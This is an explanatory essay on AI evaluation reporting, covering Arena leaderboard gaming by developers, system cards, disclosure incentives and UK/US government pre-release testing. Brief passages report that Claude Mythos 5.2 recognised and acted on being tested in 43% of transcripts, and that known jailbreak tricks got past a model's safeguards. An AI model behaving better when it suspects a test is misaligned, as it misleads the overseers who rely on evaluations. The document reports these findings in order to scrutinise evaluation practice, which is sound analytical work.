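The best-known misleading Arena score involved a different problem, in which the model on the leaderboard was not the one released to the public. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This put the model just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the two versions were different.

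The organisers published more than 2,000 of the match-ups, with the answers and votes. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They then tested the released version, which came 32nd.

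Luck across 27 tries can't explain a fall that large, since a gap of 38 points in the Cohere test spanned only nine other models. Meta's two versions behaved differently, and voters liked one much more. A Meta spokesperson described the ranked version as a chat-optimised model the company had experimented with, according to AINews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. Later, when Yann LeCun was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he admitted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was criticising Meta about several things at the time, but his account fits what the organisers had already found.

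Meta's announcement included the word "experimental", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference between versions, but most people compare scores without checking which version they belong to.

### Arena's rules and its customers

Arena has tightened its rules since then. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard lists only models the public can use. A developer that wants its score shown shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it plans to release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Under these rules, Arena would have kept Meta's experimental version off the leaderboard, or removed it once somebody noticed the difference.

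The rules on repeated tries have changed less. Developers may still test several anonymous variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Arena still shares conversation data from these tests with them. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in after release. The rule now covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, which is stricter, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes. The minimum for a stable rating is 1,000 votes.

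Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from match-ups. Singh and colleagues found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, when the list had only 47. Retiring models can make the remaining models' Bradley–Terry scores unreliable if doing so breaks the chains of shared opponents, or if visitors' questions change after a model has left.

Arena is now a large business. Its early money came from donations and grants, including some from Google's data science platform Kaggle (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so one of the companies it ranks helped to fund it. It then raised $150 million in venture capital in January 2026 and another $200 million by October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

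Arena's main product, which it launched in September 2025, gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's visitors, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Customers pay by usage, and by June 2026 the product was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, ties Arena's growth to how actively AI labs test and release models.

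LMArena promised in *AI Evaluations* to rank every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. Nothing here is evidence that paying customers get better scores, but LMArena earns more when developers test more, so it has a reason to oppose limits on testing.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Singh and colleagues' first demand was that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, with no option to withdraw one. Readers could then see that a model was the best of 27 variants and discount its score. But developers would have to reveal their failed experiments and give rivals an early look at their plans. Some would probably test elsewhere, and Arena would lose revenue and early access to new models. Arena's stated policy is to publish results only for models the public can use, and listing 26 models they can't try would confuse some visitors.

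A less demanding option is to publish only the number of variants, which Singh and colleagues also asked for. This reveals little about a developer's plans, and readers can use it with the margin of error to make the correction in the table above. The correction would be rough because the number doesn't show how much the variants really differed.

Singh and colleagues also proposed a cap, for example three private variants at a time. With *s* at 10, going from 27 tries to 3 cuts the expected luck from 20 points to 8.5. But a developer could easily get around a limit on simultaneous tests by testing three variants in each of nine rounds, so the cap has to apply to a whole model launch, as they recommended elsewhere in the paper. Developers would also lose some real improvement under a cap. If *s* and *t* are both 10, the expected real gain from choosing among variants falls from 14 points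 to 6. Arena would lose paid work, and the biggest developers would lose the most because they have the most variants to test.

Collecting new votes after a model's release is the easiest way to remove the effect of luck from its score. The chance error that helped the winning variant does not carry over to a new set of voters, so a score based only on their votes has no selection bias, no matter how many variants the developer tried. This method doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. Arena was collecting more than 2 million votes a month in 2025, so a retest with 3,000 votes would use about 0.15% of a month's votes.

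If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones, about half of the score inflation due to luck remains. Arena does not specify in its published rules whether it drops the old votes. Timing is also a problem, because a preliminary score can appear on launch day, when the developer is advertising it and journalists are writing about it. Arena could withhold the rank until the fresh votes are in, though it and its customers would lose some publicity.

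Retesting also leaves the other advantages in place. A developer that used 27 variants to learn what voters like, and collected their questions, will keep most of its lead in the retest. Reducing that lead requires limits on variants or a fairer division of the data, which are the changes that would hurt Arena and its largest customers most.

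## What do developers publish about their own tests, and can a reader check it?

Arena keeps its votes, so when critics question a score it can release some of them for others to recount. Outsiders can't recheck a developer's in-house tests this way. They learn about those tests mainly from the system card, which the developer writes. Recent cards are very long, and the one Anthropic published in June 2026 runs to 319 pages. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had worked through several earlier cards but still skipped parts of this one.

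In November 2026 Anthropic published another card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card roughly in order. The card opens with a summary of how Anthropic trained the model. The next chapter covers the tests required under Anthropic's own safety framework, which are for biological threats and the dangers of a model acting autonomously. It also includes a report on Mythos's capabilities by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Later chapters cover cyberattacks, the safeguards, and the model's safety when it works as an agent. One of the agent tests is for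 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. The card also includes an assessment of the model's welfare.

Even a document this long can leave out a lot. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June models, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. The training data matters most here, because without it nobody outside the developer can rule out that it contained the test questions.

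### Rerunning a test

Suppose Heron's card gives a score on the security benchmark and a researcher wants to check it. She needs the questions and the scoring rule, and must know exactly which version of Heron was tested. She also needs the prompts, since a change of wording can change the score, and a list of the tools Heron could use, since a model often scores higher when it can run code.

The number of tries can matter even more. If Heron has a 30% chance of solving a question on each try, it will solve about 83% of the questions at least once in five tries. The developer could truthfully report either figure. For dangerous abilities, the researcher also needs a baseline. A score of 60% on a virology test is alarming if working virologists get 40%, but much less so if they get 90%. She should also know who ran the test and who paid for it.

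Developers can easily get these details wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had labeled Fable's results as Mythos's. Anthropic had also given the wrong effort setting for Fable's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, and had failed to credit an outside group, CAIS, for its part in a biology test. Anyone who tried to reproduce the Vending-Bench result in those two days would have used the wrong setting. The card lists the corrections, so readers can at least see what changed.

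Cost is often a smaller obstacle than access. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes), so a run of 500 tasks at 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,000 plus the cost of the input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says that safeguards stop Fable from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A member of the public who reruns a biology test on Fable therefore measures the safeguards as well as the model. There are good reasons to keep the version without these safeguards from most people, but doing so means that few of them can check the results that matter most for safety.

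A reader can also challenge a card without running anything. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised it was being tested and acted on that awareness. An investigator with tools for examining the model's inner workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

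cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the card's wording made even this percentage hard to interpret, and that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The second complaint is the more serious. If Mythos behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results overstate how safe it is in use, and the 43% figure doesn't tell anyone by how much. But cheema could only raise the problem because Anthropic had measured it and published the number. A developer that never looked for evaluation awareness would have given critics less to work with.

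### What thirteen companies disclosed

Anthropic publishes more about its tests than most developers do. The best comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly survey by university researchers. It rates each of 13 companies and its flagship model on 100 yes-or-no questions. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or add information, and scores rose by nearly 10 points on average as a result.

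The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The gaps are in the questions about testing.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
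| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| How well the model's safeguards worked | 3 |
| Which outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between capability and risk reporting to companies' incentives, since high capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the company.

The average had been 58 the year before, but the two years are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only 9 were unchanged, some of the old ones became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but withheld both figures in 2025, although it was still one of the top three. Companies also became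 less willing to take part. Only 7 prepared their own reports in 2025, compared with 14 in 2024.

IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business, but OpenAI or Google might lose more by doing so. IBM probably has fewer secrets that a rival would want, because it sells mainly to other businesses and its model cost about $10 million to build.

### Harms to society

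Developers disclose still less about bias, privacy, energy use and the people who label their data. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven such topics, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough to understand the evaluation properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

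That comparison favors outside evaluations because Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for each topic. A paper on bias is in the sample because it measured bias, while a developer's report that omits bias gets a zero. The scores also measure how fully people describe a test, so a bad test can score well if it is fully described.

Developers' reporting on environmental costs has declined. Reports for the nine models in the sample released in the middle two quarters of 2022 scored about 2.1 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the 47 models from the first three quarters of 2025. The mix of developers had changed, which may explain some of the drop, but Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company. They found that Meta had reported in detail on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest model.

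Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they can't measure the electricity used to train it or find out what the data labellers earned. Only 8% of developers' reports included any information on data and moderation labour. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, and one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the gaps in the reports. Some gaps exist instead because nobody has good methods yet for measuring certain harms.

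### Promises about what a result will lead to

Even with every detail of a test, a reader may not know whether its result should have stopped the release. Many developers address this in a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

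Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for better risk management, and they chose a demanding standard. AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines developed over decades. A fairer target may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, which is still three times the median score.

The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than the grades. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and they set thresholds with words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a definite threshold, a critic can't show that a company has broken its promise. Companies have also revised their frameworks, sometimes weakening earlier commitments without a clear justification. In July 2026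 a third-party review again found leading companies backing away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### When the buyer asks the questions

AI vendors often don't say how well their systems perform, even when a customer asks directly. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 American public bodies as members, wrote a 23-question form for companies that sell AI to local government. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. The form asks how well the system currently performs, and 21 of the 39 vendors gave no results. Eighteen of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. One vendor that did give a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".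 No vendor used a public dataset on which a buyer could have tested the system.

The vendors were much better at describing what their products were for. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors, with one wanting to "maximize the eyeballs". The vendors interviewed were all from firms of no more than 200 people, with products such as survey analysis and proposal evaluation, so the findings may not apply to the companies that train frontier models. Still, they suggest that a fixed question doesn't get a useful answer when vendors face no penalty for leaving it blank.

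Some officials got better answers by using the form to start a conversation with the vendor. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". Private follow-up questions may therefore draw more candid answers than a public form, but other buyers and the public don't see those answers.

### Cards that came late or not at all

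Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card once it was generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it did not mention Google's safety framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

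Calling Gemini 2.5 experimental did not reduce any risk to the people already using it, though Google had a point that an experimental model may change and soon make its card out of date. Wan and colleagues judged Google on the same model, and Google was not among the four companies that published risk results at release.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 when it released the model in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. That judgement may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it alone. Laws have since begun to require some of these reports.

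### Why silence should give a developer away

According to a classic argument in economics, a developer should gain nothing by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose every developer has tested its model, can publish the result at no cost, and cannot lie. Suppose also that the models' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If readers assume that a silent developer's model is average, at 0.5, then every developer above 0.5 will publish. The silent ones now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and so on until all but the worst have published.

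This unravelling stops early if readers can't tell whether a developer ran the test, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A developer with a poor result can then withhold it and look the same as one that has no result.

Say that a share *p* of developers have a result and that those below a cutoff *t* stay silent. The silent group contains the untested developers, a share 1 − *p* with average quality 0.5, and the hiders, a share *pt* with average quality *t*/2. Readers judge a silent developer by the average of the whole group. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so

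*t* = [0.5(1 − *p*) + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

which gives *t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*.

| Developers with a result | Cutoff for staying silent | Hiders among all developers | Hiders among silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

If half of developers have a result, those with results below about 0.41 don't publish them. If 90% have one, the cutoff falls to about 0.24. A rule that requires testing therefore makes tested developers less likely to hide their results, even if publication stays optional, because they can less easily pass as untested.

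However, as testing spreads from 50% to 90% of developers, the share of all developers hiding a result hardly changes. The chance that a tested developer hides its result falls from 41% to 24%, but there are more results to hide. The share falls sharply only when nearly everyone tests. Readers also have to know that the tests took place, so a testing requirement will work better if developers must announce that they ran the test, even if they keep the score private.

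Real developers depart from the theory in other ways. Publishing a bad result can bring a lawsuit or help a rival, so even a developer with a middling result may prefer not to publish it. Readers also have to notice what is missing, which is hard in a 319-page card. In laboratory games that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin described in 2021, players weren't suspicious enough of opponents who withheld a number.

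The model also gives each developer a single result, but a real developer has hundreds. Heron's developer had five scores on one benchmark and published only the best. Because it had published a score, readers had no silence to make them suspicious. Selective publication may be the most common way of hiding results, given that 12 of the 13 companies in the Index published capability results and only 2 gave the means to rerun them.

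### Standard forms

A standard form could make omissions easier to notice, because readers would see which fields were blank. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary to go with each model. The developer lists the languages and kinds of input it tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, measure and prompting method next to the score. The summary also has space for safety tests and outside assessments, and Dhar and colleagues want a named team to answer challenges within a published time limit.

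Dhar and colleagues tried the format on three models. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could not fill in the measure for 6 of the 11 capability scores, and the boxes for safety tests and outside assessments stayed empty. An ordinary report with the same gaps could easily look complete. But the researchers filled in the cards themselves, so this doesn't show that developers want to use them.

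The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they got the model to perform at its best, how people do on the same test, and what result would have changed their conclusion. The standard includes a three-page template. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some at frontier AI companies, but advising on a standard doesn't commit a company to following it. Wan and colleagues drew on STREAM for the Index's questions about reproducible tests, so it has had some influence on how outsiders grade developers.

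Some of the details STREAM asks for, such as the exact questions in a weapons test, could be dangerous to publish. In those cases, a developer can publish the method and a few harmless examples, and show the rest to someone with clearance to read it.

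## What do governments see before release, and what do they tell the public?

Government testers can read the parts of a weapons or hacking test that a developer shouldn't publish, and they don't earn more when a model sells well. Britain and the United States set up testing bodies after voluntary pledges in 2023. In July, leading American developers promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, developers and governments agreed to work together on testing.

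The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) that November. Ten other countries have since created similar bodies, often with British help, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The American centre is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. The centre was called CAISI until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither AISI nor CAISSI can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

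### What a testing agreement covers

If AISI wants to test Heron before its launch, it has to agree with the developer on what its staff may do with the model. They might only be able to send requests and read answers, as a customer can. Staff would learn more from a version without safeguards, because they would see what Heron could do for a criminal who got around them. The two sides also need to agree on how long the testing lasts, who may see the results, and whether the developer can comment on a report before AISI publishes it.

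Time matters because testers may need many attempts to find a rare failure. If Heron's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts, a team that makes 300 attempts has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. A report that testers found no failures therefore means very little unless it gives the number of attempts.

The developer normally hears the findings first so that it can fix problems before launch, and the public may hear nothing. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to each company's major new models before and after release. But the agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

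The two institutes have sometimes published results anyway. In November 2024, they issued a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after its release. They reported, among other things, that publicly known tricks got past most of the safeguards the American team tested. The report could inform customers, but it came too late to influence the release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. This is good evidence that the testing finds real problems, but readers can't tell from the total how serious the problems were or how many the developers fixed.

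### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

Under the order, the agencies build a classified set of tests and choose a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", which the order does not otherwise define. A developer can volunteer a model for assessment while still working on it. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and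 the order does not require them to publish anything.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget. The order covers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside it.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models count under the order. He must consult other officials, all in the executive branch. The order doesn't make entirely clear whether he sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving him both roles, and objects that nobody outside has the authority and expertise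 to catch his mistakes.

Suppose the threshold is 10 successes on 20 classified hacking tasks, and Heron succeeds on 11. The NSA could raise the threshold to 12 because two of the tasks had turned out to be easy, or because Heron's developer had political connections in Washington and wanted an early launch. Outsiders would not know that the threshold had changed, let alone why.

The government is also a customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA isn't a neutral party, because it may be judging a model it wants to use. It may still judge the model fairly, and its experience with hacking is a good reason to involve it.

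The order rules out using this system to create a licence or any other compulsory approval for releasing models, so a developer can legally decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service points out that testing would miss the models of developers that decline, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks in the models that are tested.

In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse. TechTarget suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and the Congressional Research Service invites Congress to consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer that has seen a competitor forced to suspend access to a model has a reason to volunteer, even though the order contains no penalty.

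### The framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

By then Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of power in the presidency, had sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices for the framework. It had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the government's legal basis for the scheme, and it filed the suit on 1 September to enforce that request.

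*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that officials are now choosing which companies can release models and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. It adds that the administration has used its regulatory powers to play companies off against one another, and has retaliated against companies that limited how the government could use their models.

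Some of this goes beyond the published evidence. The order disclaims any power to license models, and it names the officials in charge. But it only calls for a framework, which might contain conditions that make refusal very difficult or might be a harmless timetable. The government could settle much of the argument by releasing the framework's text.

The administration agreed in September to produce documents but declined in late October to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices in the suit, refused in a letter. American freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified material and trade secrets, but agencies generally have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from them, and a list of participating companies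 seems unlikely to help anyone hack.

### CAISSI stops publishing

The Commerce Department's centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That research could have given the public a second view of the same models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

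The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, this budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre also has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST now runs the centre as well.

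Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

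The move could help a small centre with no permanent director, whose work senior officials can easily overlook. People close to the president might also get it more money. But the White House is also promoting American AI companies abroad and negotiating voluntary commitments with them, and critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or bury findings to suit the industry. An informal reporting line would make this difficult to prove, because there may be no written instruction for Congress to request.

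The centre now publishes no reports, so a missing report on Heron wouldn't make anyone suspicious, as it would if reports were routine.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of models' chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark may help other testers, but people need a particular model's test results to know whether it is dangerous.

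Meanwhile, the administration has asked developers to do more of the checking themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements, welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and some leading companies as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. Trump called in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. In October his AI task force went further and told developers to report security incidents.

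### Britain loses early access and gets it back

AISI depends on American companies, so it also depends on the American government. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

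Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government software, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model, even people in an allied government. A senior US official gave Politico a blunter reason, that the companies are American, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

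That is hard to reconcile with AISI's usual practice of testing models before release, unless the policy had always been for the Americans to test before the British. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes the request as a matter of order. But a delay can amount to a refusal if the launch date doesn't move. Suppose Heron is ready 40 days before launch and American officials take their full 30 days, leaving AISI with 10. If AISI's staff make 100 attempts a day, their chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 failure drops from 98% with 40 days of testing to 63% with 10.

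Anthropic had already kept another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI that month. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also attributes this to the White House, but describes an order where other reports describe a request. The difference matters legally, but it may matter less to a company that sells to the US government and hopes to avoid regulation.

The White House changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, following private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately commented. Butcher adds that the restored access covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well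 as Anthropic and OpenAI. The reversal allows developers to share models but does not require them to, and neither article names a model that AISI had received since.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but listed its lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. They pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

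In a BBC interview on 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing, arguing that a British law could deprive the country of access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

He may be right about the risk. Britain is a smaller market than the United States or the EU, and a developer could release a model there late or not at all. A British law also wouldn't bind the White House, so a company could face contradictory demands from the two governments. Yet the September episode weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because AISI lost its access even though it had not fallen out with the companies. The disagreement is largely about what a developer would do if Britain made testing a condition of sale. If it would comply to keep its British customers, the committee's approach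 would achieve a lot with few drawbacks. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow.

AISI has more money coming. The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

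### What AISI told the public in November

AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about the growing risks from AI. He read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and had AISI publish it that afternoon. In the passages of the letter included in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, AISI reports evidence that companies are speeding up AI development by using AI to build their next models. It also warns, while stressing the uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI also wrote in the letter that it had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

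This public warning was far more candid than those governments usually give about a technology they are also trying to promote. It also shows how a public body can describe a danger without revealing a company's secrets. But its judgements are about the whole field, so a hospital choosing between two models can't use them to find out whether either did badly in AISI's tests.

The letter did at least open the Prime Minister to questions from MPs. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers' own pre-release tests were thorough enough. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she gave him two weeks to reply and told him that she intended to publish both the question and the answer. If a minister declines to give details in such a reply, the public can see that.

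### How much secrecy is justified?

Governments have good reasons to keep some information about their tests secret. A record of the attacks that Heron completed, with the prompts that worked, would show criminals how to repeat them. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them, and publishing an exact threshold could tempt a developer to present a model that scored just below it.

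Developers also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service notes that those that join the American scheme may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. A leak of the answers could help a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Storing this information on government computers also makes them a better target for hackers, so officials have a reason to ask for less as well as to guard what they receive.

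The effect of publicity on candour is harder to judge. A developer that expects its worst results to appear in the newspapers can give testers less time or a weaker version of the model, or stop volunteering for tests. Kuehnert and colleagues found that officials who bought AI for local government got more honest answers in private. But Anthropic continued to work with AISI after the two institutes published the unflattering finding about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. This is one case, and Anthropic publishes more than most companies, but it suggests that some publicity is compatible with voluntary access.

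One argument against secrecy is that it can hide ordinary mistakes, like those that went unnoticed in FrontierMath's private problems. If the NSA's test has a fault that makes dangerous models look harmless, the people most likely to notice the fault may not have clearance to see the test.

Secrecy also lets others invoke the government's authority. Google, for example, cited AISI's testing when it defended its record on Gemini 2.5. People might assume from this that AISI was satisfied, when they know only that it ran some tests. If a government lets companies advertise its tests, it should tell the public what those tests covered.

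The reasons for secrecy apply to some kinds of information much more than others.

| Information | Main reason to withhold it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and successful attacks | Criminals could copy them; developers could train on them | Testers and outside assessors with clearance |
| Threshold for a covered model | Developers could aim just below it | Outside assessors and selected legislators |
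| Weaknesses found in a model | Attackers could use them before the developer fixes them | Developer at once; public after the fix, where safe |
| Length of testing and kind of access | Little | Public |
| Names of participating companies | Embarrassment for those that decline | Public |
| Rules for choosing trusted partners | Little | Public |
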